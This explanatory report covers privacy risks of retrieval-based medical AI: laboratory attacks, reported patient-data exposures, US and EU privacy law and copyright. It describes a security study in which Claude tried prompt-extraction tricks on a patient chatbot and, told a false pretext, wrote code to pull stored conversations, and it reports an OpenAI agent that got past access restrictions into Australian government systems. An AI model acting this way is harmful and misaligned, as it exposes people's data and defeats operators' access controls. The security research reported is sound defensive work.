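The tests used public or de-identified data, and nobody attacked a working hospital system. Li and colleagues' database held 8,000 records, while a large hospital system may hold millions of notes. A larger database contains more similar records, so the search may miss the one the attacker is testing. The same number of extraction queries would also reach a smaller share of the records, though more records would be at risk in total.

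The studies also tested models of different ages. The poisoning studies included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the main tests of data extraction used GPT-4o and small open models, and the membership studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Newer models may be better at refusing an explicit request to copy private text. They may also answer detailed questions more accurately, which could make membership inference easier.

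An attacker also needs permission to ask questions, and most outsiders can't use a hospital's internal tool. An employee who can already open the records has little reason to infer whether they exist. The attacks are more relevant to tools that search records their users aren't allowed to read, such as a chatbot for patients that searches one shared database for everyone.

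## Reported exposures of patient data

Most of the exposures reported so far from working systems happened because a system didn't check who was requesting patient data or because an employee sent the data to an outside company. None of the reported exposures involved an attack like those in the experiments above.

### Conversations stored by a patient chatbot

The best-documented case comes from a security assessment rather than a breach notice. In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) examined a public chatbot that answered patients' questions from a retrieval database of eight documents, including patient-education materials and scientific articles. They don't name the chatbot, its developer or the disease it covers, partly to avoid helping attackers.

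The researchers first tested what the chatbot would reveal in conversation. They connected Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to a browser and had it try to obtain the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot. Claude asked for the instructions directly, told the chatbot to enter a debug mode, and requested a French translation and a poem about the chatbot's purpose. The chatbot mostly deflected these requests, so a tester who stopped there might have concluded that it was fairly secure.

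The researchers then looked at the messages between the browser and the server, which anyone can view with Chrome's built-in developer tools. In a safe design, the browser sends the question and receives an answer with its citations, and everything else stays on the server. This chatbot's page sent the entire configuration with every question. This included the system prompt, the names of the models, the search settings, the internal address of the retrieval database, and a blank field for the database's access key.

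The server also returned stored material without requiring a login. Some requests returned the passages of all eight documents, along with their embeddings, and the researchers could reassemble the passages into the full texts. Another request returned the 1,000 most recent exchanges between patients and the chatbot. Each record contained the patient's question, the chatbot's answer, the time and a keyword. The records were in several languages and went back several months. Typing in the question box also exposed earlier users' questions, because the server included them in the suggestions it sent to the browser.

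The records had no names or other direct identifiers, and one person may have written many of them. But people asking about their health often include details that could identify them to someone who knows them. The chatbot covers a particular disease, so using it also suggests that the user has the disease or cares for someone who does.

The service stored complete questions and answers without any sign to its users, although its published description had promised that it did not store personal information or chat histories. The system prompt that the researchers found was short and generic. It had none of the safety instructions implied by the description, which presented the prompt as a carefully designed, patient-centred text that AI specialists had validated.

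Madrid-García and Rujas reported the problems to the developers in April 2026, and the developers took the chatbot offline to fix it. The researchers did not have the server's logs, so it is unclear whether anyone else had read the conversations before then. Nobody outside the case can check the findings because the service has not been named. However, the researchers reproduced every finding by hand, and the developers' response suggests they took the report seriously.

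Claude also helped to find the exposed data. The researchers falsely told it that they had built the chatbot, and it did not refuse any of their requests, including one for code to extract the stored conversations. A person with little security training and an ordinary subscription could therefore probably have done much the same. Madrid-García and Rujas point out that later models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers, are far more capable. Developers can also use such models to test a chatbot's security before they release it.

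Reviewing the chatbot's answers would not have revealed these exposures. Madrid-García and Rujas cite an analysis in which about 95% of evaluations of medical language models focused on output accuracy, and they found that published assessments rarely cover the security of the surrounding software.

### Serviceaide and Catholic Health

A much larger exposure involved Serviceaide, a California company that provides IT support to Catholic Health, a group of six hospitals and other facilities in western New York. Serviceaide kept some of the group's data in Elasticsearch, a common search program. Developers can use Elasticsearch to find passages for a language model, but many companies use it for searches that involve no AI.

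According to Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), a letter to patients, some Catholic Health patient data was publicly available from 19 September to 5 November 2024. The HIPAA Journal's *Unsecured Serviceaide Database Exposed Data of 483,000 Catholic Health Patients* reported that the database held information on 483,126 patients and that anyone who found it could open it without logging in. The data varied by patient but could include Social Security numbers, prescriptions, clinical information, and email addresses with passwords. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but could not rule this out.

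Serviceaide learned of the exposure on 15 November 2024. A contractor took until March 2025 to identify whose data was in the database, and the letters are dated May, almost six months after the discovery. The company later agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle a lawsuit over the breach, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Serviceaide Pays $1.8 Million to Settle Data Breach Litigation*. That is less than $4 per patient before legal fees are deducted.

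Reports differ on whether AI was involved in the exposure. Becker's Hospital Review headlined its report *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients*. *Incident 1070* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, states that the exposed database was part of the company's "agentic AI infrastructure". The entry's automatic classification lists AI as the main cause.

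Serviceaide's letter about the data leak never mentions AI and describes the company as a provider of IT support management. SecurityWeek described the leak as one at an enterprise software firm. Serviceaide does sell AI agents, which probably explains why some headlines linked the leak to AI. Neither Serviceaide nor Catholic Health had answered BankInfoSecurity's questions when it published *Agentic AI Tech Firm Says Health Data Leak Affects 483,000* (2025).

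The letter doesn't give the database's purpose, so an AI system may have used it. But there is no good evidence that one did, and none that AI caused the exposure. Similar mistakes have happened without any reported role for AI. Inmediata, a company that processes health insurance claims, exposed the data of 1.6 million people on the web in 2019, according to BankInfoSecurity. An unsecured server at a small Californian imaging provider also exposed patients' scans.

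### Staff who send patient data to AI tools

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore began notifying 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). Colon also traced the exposure to an employee (2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*). The data was in a spreadsheet about admissions and treatment between May and September 2026, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). The data included names, medical record numbers, treatment dates and medications, but no Social Security numbers.

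The hospital found the upload during an internal review. It had the employee delete the file and the conversation, and asked the AI company to delete the data. The account doesn't name the company or confirm that it complied. The company may still have a copy after a user deletes a conversation, so the hospital has to rely on the company's word that the data is gone.

Other hospitals have reported similar uploads, including some by researchers. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that a study file was mistakenly uploaded to an external AI platform on 25 May. The file may have included medical record numbers, dates of birth and some details of orthopaedic care. The mistake happened even though an ethics board had approved the study.

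Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reported that an upload of patient data at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York also involved radiology AI research, and that the institution discovered it on 6 September. 葉 (2026), in *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*, drawing on coverage by The HIPAA Journal, dates the uploads to 10 to 20 June, about 11 weeks before the discovery. The data had no patient names but included record numbers, examination dates and clinical information. A hospital employee could look up patients by their record numbers, though an outsider would find it hard to identify them that way.

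葉 also describes cases at two mental health facilities run by Washington State. An employee at one repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries, uploading patients' names, diagnoses and medications. The uploads affected 12 patients there and 4 at the other facility. These numbers are small, but a named person's psychiatric diagnosis is far more sensitive than most entries in a spreadsheet of admissions.

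Staff can also send patient data to a tool made for doctors. Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026), which relays a report by STAT. Monument's chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections to the block. Mount Sinai, by contrast, has put the same product inside its record system. The same question could be acceptable at one hospital and a privacy incident at another, depending partly on what each has approved and agreed with the vendor.

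OpenEvidence's retrieval database contains published literature, so the privacy risk at Monument Health came from the doctor's questions. A doctor can often ask a useful question without revealing who the patient is. In the beta-blocker example, the doctor only needs to enter the patient's approximate age, the time since the heart attack and the measure of heart function, without the patient's name or the rest of the chart. But pasting in a whole note is quicker than picking out those facts.

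None of these reports describes an outsider reading the uploaded data. The known harm is that the hospitals lost control of it.

### An OpenAI agent in Australian government systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026). The agent was looking for statistics on Australian health spending as part of an internal evaluation. It also opened public and non-public files on other government systems, including those of a national health statistics agency and the health department of the state of Victoria.

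Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" and tried other routes when it was blocked by access restrictions. OpenAI discovered the activity in August while reviewing its models' behaviour. On 10 September, almost three months after the event, it notified the agency that runs the portal.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal Medicare information. The Australian investigation was still under way in late September, so this is mainly the company's own finding. On present evidence, the incident did not expose patient data. It still matters to hospitals that give agents a live connection to their records, because an agent searching for an answer may go beyond the limits its instructions imply. These hospitals need to restrict what the agent's account can open and check what the agent does.

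### Sorting the cases by cause

The table sorts the cases by main cause. "Open storage" means outsiders could reach the database directly. "Missing login checks" means an application returned stored data without checking who requested it. The categories overlap because the Serviceaide database also had no working login check.

| Case | Reported extent | Main cause | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
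| Patient chatbot | 1,000 most recent exchanges | Missing login checks | The chatbot collected the data |
| Serviceaide | 483,126 patients | Open storage | None established |
| Johns Hopkins Bayview | 3,182 patients | Staff sending data out | An AI tool received the data |
| Loma Linda | No number in the notice | Staff sending data out | An AI tool received the data |
| Weill Cornell | Some patients | Staff sending data out | AI tools received the data |
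| Washington State facilities | 16 patients | Staff sending data out | ChatGPT received the data |
| Monument Health | More than 100 records | Staff sending data out | A retrieval tool received the data |
| Australian Medicare | No known patient records | Agent bypassing access limits | The agent caused the incident |

None of these cases had a cause specific to retrieval, such as a search fetching another patient's note and the model repeating it in an answer. The patient chatbot comes closest, because it exposed passages, embeddings and search settings that only a retrieval system has. But the passages came from educational and scientific documents. The sensitive conversations were stored separately, and a chatbot without retrieval could have leaked them in the same way.

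Retrieval can still make ordinary mistakes more harmful. If the chatbot's eight documents had been clinic notes, the same missing checks would have exposed every note in full.

### Why the laboratory attacks are missing

None of the reports describes data extraction or membership inference, although the security experiments give reason to expect both. None describes the poisoning of a medical database either.

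One explanation is that attackers have easier options. In the experiments, even the best extraction attack needed many queries and reached only part of the database. The patient chatbot's server returned 1,000 exchanges for a single request, and the Serviceaide database was open to anyone who found it. Most attempts to obtain the chatbot's instructions through conversation also failed, but they were visible in the browser.

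The attacks may also go unnoticed. An open database or an uploaded spreadsheet leaves evidence that a hospital can find later, but membership inference can leave only a few reasonable medical questions in the log, which the hospital would have little reason to investigate. The lack of reported membership inference attacks is therefore weak evidence that they don't occur. The lack of reports is somewhat better evidence against cruder extraction attacks, which flood a system with odd queries, but only where somebody reads the logs.

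Many hospital tools are open only to staff, which may also keep membership inference attacks rare. For now, a hospital with a limited security budget has more reason to check its logins, its storage and its staff's use of outside tools than to buy a defence against these attacks.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often exposures happen. All the hospital cases here are American, probably in part because US rules require hospitals and their vendors to tell patients about certain breaches. A service outside those rules may never have to report anything. The patient chatbot's problems became known only because two researchers looked for them. Their study doesn't name the service, so its users can't learn from the study that their questions were exposed.

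Hospitals also have to notice an upload before they can report it, which is hard when an employee uses a personal account, perhaps on a personal phone. 葉 cites survey data from The HIPAA Journal in which 40% of hospital staff said they had found colleagues using unapproved AI tools, and 20% admitted to using one themselves. These figures suggest that the published cases are a small fraction of the total, although staff can use an unapproved tool without giving it patient data.

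The HIPAA Journal also reports a finding by Netskope, a security company, that PHI is the most common type of sensitive data that healthcare workers upload to personal cloud services, AI apps and other unapproved places. Netskope sells products that control such uploads, so it benefits if hospitals worry about them. The finding doesn't show what share of AI use involves patient data.

Nobody can calculate a rate without that share. A single report from Monument Health is compatible with identifiable patient data appearing in one in 10,000 of OpenEvidence's roughly 40 million monthly queries, which would be 4,000 queries a month, or in one in a million, which would be 40.

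The number of patients in a notice doesn't measure harm either. The 483,126 people in the Serviceaide case are those whose data was in the database, whether or not anyone read it. There is also no good evidence that AI was involved in that case, yet it would make up more than 99% of a count of patients affected by "AI incidents" if it were added to the staff uploads with published numbers, which involved roughly 3,300 patients in total.

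## What privacy law requires

In the US, the legal protection of a medical record depends mainly on who holds it and for whom, not on how sensitive it is. The same record can have strong protection at a hospital and much less on the patient's phone. The beta-blocker patient's record could reach a language model through a tool the hospital has approved, a doctor who pastes it into an unapproved tool, or the patient, who connects it to a consumer chatbot. The table shows how US law treats each route.

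| | Hospital's approved tool | Doctor's unapproved tool | Patient's consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | HIPAA | HIPAA for the hospital, consumer law for the AI company | Federal consumer law and state health-data laws |
| Who answers for the data | The hospital and its vendors | Mainly the hospital | The chatbot company |
| What the patient can demand | A copy, corrections, notice of a breach | The same from the hospital, little from the AI company | Whatever the company promised, plus any state-law rights |

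### The hospital's approved tool

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main US law on medical privacy. It applies to covered entities, which are health insurers, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and providers that bill electronically. The identifiable health information they hold is called protected health information (PHI).

A company that handles PHI for a covered entity, such as a hospital, is a business associate. The hospital must sign a business associate agreement with the company before sharing any PHI. The agreement limits what the company may do with the PHI and requires it to protect the data, report breaches, and, if feasible, return or destroy the PHI when the agreement ends. If the company rents space for the retrieval database from a cloud provider, that provider is also a business associate. The Department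 of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, can penalize each of them for its own violations.

Hospitals should check whether the contract lets the vendor de-identify the data. HIPAA does not apply to a de-identified copy, so the vendor may be able to use it for its own products.

Under HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule, covered entities and business associates must also make reasonable efforts to use, share and request only as much PHI as the purpose requires. The rule exempts requests by providers and disclosures to them for treatment, so a cardiologist can ask another hospital for a patient's whole chart. The exemption doesn't cover disclosures to an AI vendor, which isn't a provider, or the hospital's internal uses, so the hospital still has to decide which staff and tools need which data. To answer the beta-blocker question, a tool might need the medication list, the heart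 scan and the discharge letter, but probably not the notes from a psychiatric admission ten years earlier.

The patient can demand a copy of the record and ask the hospital to correct it. Corrections matter more once a language model uses the chart, because an outdated medication list can cause an error each time the model draws on it. The right to a copy covers records that the hospital uses to make decisions about the patient, which could include an AI answer that a doctor relied on. The hospital doesn't have to also provide the duplicate of the chart stored in the retrieval database.

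HIPAA lets a hospital use PHI for treatment, payment and its own operations without the patient's permission, so patients can't veto the tool. HIPAA also gives them no general right to have their records deleted. Patients may not even know that the tool exists. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares two surveys from this year. In one, 16% of US adults said their healthcare providers had ever used AI in their care. In the other, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their practices. The physicians' figure counts any of 17 uses and includes 9% who weren't sure which ones their practices used, but the gap is still very large.

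HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and business associates to analyse the risks to electronic PHI, control who can open it, and keep records of access. These requirements apply to a retrieval database as well as the main chart. Encryption is "addressable", which means an organisation must use it where that is reasonable, or document why it isn't and adopt a reasonable alternative.

In January 2025, HHS proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule that would make encryption and multi-factor login mandatory, with few exceptions, and require an inventory of the technology that handles PHI. The changes are not in force, and the existing rule still applies. HHS has reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action" and now projects a final decision in July 2027 instead of May 2026, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026).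 Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are only planning estimates.

### The doctor's unapproved tool

Suppose the doctor instead pastes the chart into a chatbot whose owner has no contract with the hospital. HIPAA doesn't permit this disclosure without a business associate agreement, even if the doctor wants help with treatment and the AI company keeps the text safe. HIPAA exempts disclosures to another provider for treatment from this requirement, but an AI company isn't a provider.

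The hospital is responsible to the patient and to HHS for this. The AI company's obligations are less clear. A company can become a business associate by handling PHI for a covered entity, even without a signed contract. Under HHS guidance for cloud companies, one that discovers PHI on its servers must either comply with HIPAA or return or destroy the data. It is unclear how this guidance applies to a chatbot company whose terms forbid such uploads and which doesn't know about them. The patient has no account with the company and may not know its name, and so would have difficulty requesting anything from it.

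HIPAA doesn't restrict the doctor's question if it contains no identifiable information. The law provides two ways to de-identify data:

- **Safe harbor.** The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most address details, and every part of a date except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.
- **Expert determination.** A person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents the analysis.

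Safe harbor is a strict checklist. The radiology data from Weill Cornell had no names, but either its record numbers or its examination dates would have been enough to fail. A question about a 62-year-old whose heart pumps out 57% of its blood would probably pass, because only ages over 89 count as identifiers. A question that mentions "a heart attack 14 months ago" is less certain to pass, because anyone who sees the date of the question can work out the month of the heart attack. Writing "more than a year ago" avoids that problem and should get the same answer.

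A whole clinical note is much harder to de-identify than a short question because it may mention details such as a daughter's name or an accident that was in the local news. Expert determination can consider such details and who will receive the data, but it is impractical to commission an expert for one question during a clinic.

If the doctor did send PHI, the law presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the disclosure compromised the data. The hospital must consider at least the following:

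- what the data included and how easily it could identify patients
- who received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has since reduced the risk

Written confirmation that the AI company had deleted the file would help the hospital's case, and so would evidence that no person had opened it.

If the hospital can't show a low probability that the data was compromised, it must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after it discovers the breach. When a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify HHS within that time, and HHS publishes the case. It can report smaller breaches to HHS once a year. Many uploads by staff involve far fewer than 500 patients, as at Monument Health and the Washington State facilities, which is another reason so few become widely known. Patients can complain to HHS but can't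 sue under HIPAA, although state law may allow a claim.

### The patient's consumer chatbot

When a patient connects a record to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA requires the hospital to provide the record but usually doesn't bind the company that receives it. The company isn't the hospital's business associate because it works for the patient. This is probably why OpenAI keeps hospitals and insurers out of Health in ChatGPT. The hospital can warn the patient about an app, but it generally can't refuse to send the record because it dislikes the app's privacy policy.

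A new HIPAA rule, published by HHS on 19 November 2026, will make these transfers faster. *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026) reports that hospitals will have 15 calendar days to act on a request instead of 30. They can still take one extension of up to 30 days, so the longest wait falls from 60 days to 45. They must also send an electronic copy through the patient's chosen health app if they can readily produce one that way, and they can't charge for access through an app or portal. Hospitals have until 19 July 2027 to comply.

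Once the company has the record, the patient depends heavily on the company's own promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and breaking a privacy promise can be deceptive. *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026), a page from an app developer, lists FTC orders against BetterHelp, GoodRx and Cerebral. BetterHelp had told people seeking therapy that their health data would stay private, but the FTC alleged that it shared data with Facebook and other companies for advertising.

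This kind of protection covers only what a company has promised, so a company that promises little can do a lot with the data. It can also change its terms later. As described earlier, OpenAI promised in July not to train on conversations that used connected records, but by November this depended on the user's settings. Such a change isn't unlawful in itself. But the FTC warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly loosening their terms, especially for data they already hold, could be unfair or deceptive, so it matters how the company tells users and whether the new terms apply to old conversations.

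For companies outside HIPAA, the FTC also has a Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and that a company manages mainly for the individual. A service that combines a patient's hospital records with Apple Health data appears to fit that description, although the FTC has not announced a decision about Health in ChatGPT. After a breach, the company must notify the affected people and the FTC, within 60 days if the breach affects 500 or more people.

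Under this rule, a "breach" includes sharing health data without the user's authorization, as well as hacking. The FTC took that position in *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021), before it had ever enforced the rule. It withdrew the statement in 2026, partly because an amended version of the rule had replaced it in 2024, according to the FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement*. The rule is still in effect, and the same document cites a case that the FTC and several states brought in July 2026 against Hims & Hers, a telehealth company, over its privacy practices. But the rule mainly requires companies to tell people about a breach, and it sets few limits on what they may do with the data before one.

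Some state laws fill part of this gap, so a patient's rights over the same record depend on the state. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get a person's consent before collecting their health data, unless it needs the data for a service the person requested. The company needs separate consent to share the data for other purposes and a signed authorization to sell it. People can have their data deleted and can sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue, and Utah restricts what mental health chatbots may do with users' data.

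### The same record in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in general, so it still protects a record that leaves the health system. Health data belongs to a special category that organisations may process only under listed exceptions. The most relevant are explicit consent and the provision of healthcare under a duty of professional secrecy. An organisation also needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds, such as a legal obligation or a task in the public interest.

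Responsibility depends on who decides why and how to process the data. The controller makes those decisions, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. On the first route, the hospital is normally the controller and the vendor its processor, under a contract similar to a business associate agreement. If the vendor uses the records to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

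If a doctor pastes a patient's chart into an unapproved tool, the hospital generally must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless a risk to the patient is unlikely. It must also tell the patient if the risk is high. On the third route, a consumer chatbot company would itself be a controller and would normally need the patient's explicit consent. The biggest difference from the US is that the patient could still demand a copy of their data, a correction or deletion, and could complain to the data protection authority.

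Purpose limitation means that an organisation may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for another, incompatible one. The most detailed guidance on how this applies to retrieval is *Datenschutzrechtliche Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*, which the DSK, a conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, adopted in October 2025. The guidance covers retrieval in general, does not treat hospitals separately, and mostly assumes that one organisation runs the whole system on its own premises.

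According to the DSK, an organisation needs a legal basis for creating and storing embeddings, as it does for other processing. It should also check whether the embeddings still serve the purpose for which it collected the data. Using the beta-blocker patient's chart to help their own doctor treat them probably serves that purpose. Searching the same chart to answer questions about other patients is harder to justify. The DSK recommends separating the database by purpose and assigning each employee the right role before a search. These measures would also limit the data extraction described earlier.

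The DSK also warns that the model may have learned about the same person in training, for example from a news article, and could combine that information with the retrieved record. This might violate purpose limitation, and the answer might not show that the model had combined the two. But the DSK sees an advantage in retrieval over training, because a hospital can control who may search which records but can't set such limits on what a model has learned.

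### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, though most of its effects are still years away. It adds to the GDPR's rules on patients' access to their own records and on the reuse of records for research, policy and product development.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation in general, but not yet its main rights and duties |
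| 26 March 2029 | Patients' new rights over summaries and prescriptions; reuse of most kinds of health data |
| 26 March 2031 | The same rights over medical images, test results and discharge reports; reuse of genetic and some other data |

Patients will have immediate, free electronic access to these records. They will also be able to add information, restrict which professionals see parts of their record, and find out who has opened it. A log of who has opened a record would be useful with AI agents if it distinguished an agent's searches from those of the doctor who started the agent.

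A company or researcher that wants to reuse records will apply to a public body for a permit. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms, and improving care with data from other patients. The second purpose could perhaps cover a search for similar cases. But permit holders must work inside a secure environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data, so they couldn't copy the records into a commercial retrieval database. Patients can opt out of reuse, with some exceptions for important public purposes.

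### A request for deletion

Suppose a German hospital has copied a patient's chart into a retrieval database. Under the GDPR, the patient can demand its deletion if, for example, the hospital no longer needs the data or the patient has withdrawn the consent on which the hospital relied. The hospital has one month to respond, and two more if the request is complex.

German law requires doctors to keep treatment records for ten years, so the hospital will probably keep the original chart. But that duty doesn't automatically justify an extra copy for an AI tool. If the tool relies on the patient's consent, the patient can withdraw that consent. If the hospital argues that it needs the copy to provide care, it has to explain why the chart alone isn't enough. That argument may be good during treatment but weak five years later.

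If the request succeeds, the hospital has to look in many places.

| Where the data is | How to remove it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original document | Wait until the retention period ends | The next update copies it into the database again |
| Passages | Find them by patient number and delete them | Some passages may have lost the number during indexing |
| Embeddings | Delete them along with the passages | Some databases hide an entry first and erase it later |
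| Caches | Clear them or let them expire | A stored answer may not be linked to the patient |
| Logs | Delete or redact prompts and answers | The logs may contain whole retrieved passages |
| Backups | Let them expire on a schedule | Restoring a backup brings the record back |

The hospital should first block the record from searches, which takes effect at once even if the full deletion takes weeks. It also needs a short list of excluded patient numbers, because otherwise a nightly update could index the original chart again or a restored backup could undo the deletion. The list is also personal data, but it contains much less than the chart.

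The DSK considers this kind of deletion feasible because the hospital can locate and remove individual entries in the documents and the database. Deleting them doesn't remove anything a model learned from the chart in training.

Each prompt contains the retrieved passages, so a log of complete prompts becomes a second, easily overlooked collection of patient records, perhaps on the model company's servers. The hospital must make sure that its processors delete their copies too. It may have good reasons to keep some logs, such as investigating a security problem or defending a legal claim, but it can often keep the time, user and document numbers without the text. Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025) recommends minimal logging, among other measures, for complying with the GDPR.

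Regulators are somewhat flexible about backups because removing one patient's data from an encrypted archive is often impractical. Britain's data protection authority, which applies a very similar law, accepts that data may remain in a backup for a while if the organisation puts it "beyond use". Washington State's health-data law allows up to six months to delete data from backups.

Courts can also stop a company from deleting data. In 2025, a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and the order lasted several months. Companies that promise to delete data therefore usually make an exception for legal obligations, which a patient may not notice until it applies.

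### Whether embeddings are personal data

As described earlier, researchers have recovered patients' names from embeddings of clinical notes. In their review of the field, *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots*, Guan, Kwok and colleagues (2025) warn that such reconstruction could help re-identify people even in collections that their owners consider de-identified.

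In a typical medical system, embeddings are fairly clearly personal data, because the database stores each one with its passage and often a patient number, so the hospital can easily identify the patient. The DSK describes a database of this kind and holds that people have rights over it as far as it processes personal data. Its guidance leaves open the harder question of whether an embedding is personal data when it is stored without text or a patient number.

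Suppose the hospital keeps the passages and sends a search company only embeddings with random codes. The embeddings are still personal data for the hospital, which can match the codes to patients, but they may not be for the search company. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. It depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably be expected to use to identify the person.

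A search company that also runs the embedding model could probably reconstruct short texts, so it would have trouble arguing that the data is anonymous. It would have a better argument if the passages were long and the hospital had removed the names before creating the embeddings. The court's decision wasn't about embeddings, so these are predictions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a similar case-by-case approach to AI models in 2024. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant.

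HIPAA's rules don't mention embeddings. An embedding with a record number attached is clearly protected health information (PHI). Without one, a hospital might argue that the embedding contains none of the 18 identifiers that must be removed under the safe harbor method, but the list ends with "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", which could arguably include an embedding. According to HHS guidance, knowing about studies of re-identification doesn't give a hospital "actual knowledge" that its own data is identifiable. The published attacks on embeddings therefore don't automatically rule out safe harbor, though an expert determination would have to address them.

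If the hospital properly de-identifies the text before creating embeddings from it, the embeddings shouldn't be protected health information, because the text no longer is. De-identifying first is legally safer, but it doesn't suit a tool that has to find a particular patient's record.

### Patients' control over their own records

Supporters of consumer access argue that patients should be able to use their own records as they wish, including with an AI tool that their hospital wouldn't choose. HHS takes a similar view of access, arguing that parts of the old HIPAA rules may have discouraged patients from getting their records, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office, the GAO. Paula Stannard, who directs HIPAA enforcement at HHS, is "convinced" that the new rule will improve data sharing and care coordination (Hughes, 2026,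 *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*).

Some supporters of the new HIPAA rule have a commercial interest. *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari welcomed the rule and wanted simpler identity checks and records that AI can use. Valdes founded b.well, OpenAI's partner for connecting patient records. But doctors also see benefits. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports that Jordan Dale, who oversees medical information and AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants patients to use ChatGPT's health features as long as they show him the conversation. Dale also advises them to think carefully before sharing records with tools outside HIPAA.

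When a patient's records go to a company that HIPAA doesn't cover, the minimum-necessary rule no longer applies, HHS can't penalize the company under that law, and in many states the patient has no specific health-data rights against it. A lawyer in a divorce or injury case might also seek the patient's conversations with the model, which may reveal more than the chart because the patient has added worries and guesses.

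Even records covered by HIPAA can be shared, sold or handed to the government in ways that might surprise patients, as the health law scholar Jennifer Oliva pointed out in an article that Techdirt republished in September 2026. Moving a record to a chatbot therefore reduces protection that was already limited. A patient who gets help understanding a confusing diagnosis may reasonably accept that if they know about the difference.

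It isn't clear that most patients know HIPAA doesn't protect the data they give to certain apps. The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, a bill in the US Senate, would originally have required these apps to tell users so in advance and let them opt out. The Senate's health committee removed that requirement before approving the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a post by the health-data company Sahha that quotes the text.

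The rest of the bill would protect the data rather than restrict patients' access to it. HHS would have 18 months to write privacy, security and breach rules for health data outside HIPAA, with protection at least comparable to HIPAA's. It would have a year to write rules on how the minimum-necessary standard applies to data used to "operate" an AI model. Those rules could limit how much of a chart a retrieval system may put in a prompt, in both hospital tools and consumer chatbots. The bill had not become law when Sahha published its post in September.

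## Copyright, licences and data-use agreements

The developer of a medical AI tool can keep patients' data private and still have no right to use the guidelines and articles the tool searches. If the developer copies them without permission, the copyright owner may be able to stop the copying or claim damages. A contract, such as a website's terms or a data-use agreement, may separately forbid copying. The main US lawsuit over retrieval was still undecided in early November 2026, so nobody knows how much risk developers take by copying without permission.

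### Where copying happens

Suppose a heart society sells access to the newer beta-blocker guideline, and a developer adds the guideline to a tool for doctors. The tool can copy the text at four points.

| Step | What the system copies | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the document | The whole guideline | Did the developer have lawful access and a right to copy? |
| Storing passages | The whole guideline again, in pieces | How long may the developer keep it? |
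| Building the prompt | A few passages, perhaps sent to another company's model | Does a brief copy need permission too? |
| Writing the answer | The guideline's wording, or only its facts | Is the answer too similar to the original? |

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025, concludes that retrieval involves reproducing works whether the system searches a stored database or fetches a page when the user asks. A live connection therefore still copies the text, even though it avoids creating a permanent database. The copy in the prompt may be short-lived, but many chat systems save conversations, which can preserve the retrieved text.

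The Office's views don't bind courts. This report is also only a "pre-publication version", released during a shake-up of the Office's leadership, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) noted. Still, the report is the most detailed official US account of how copyright applies to retrieval.

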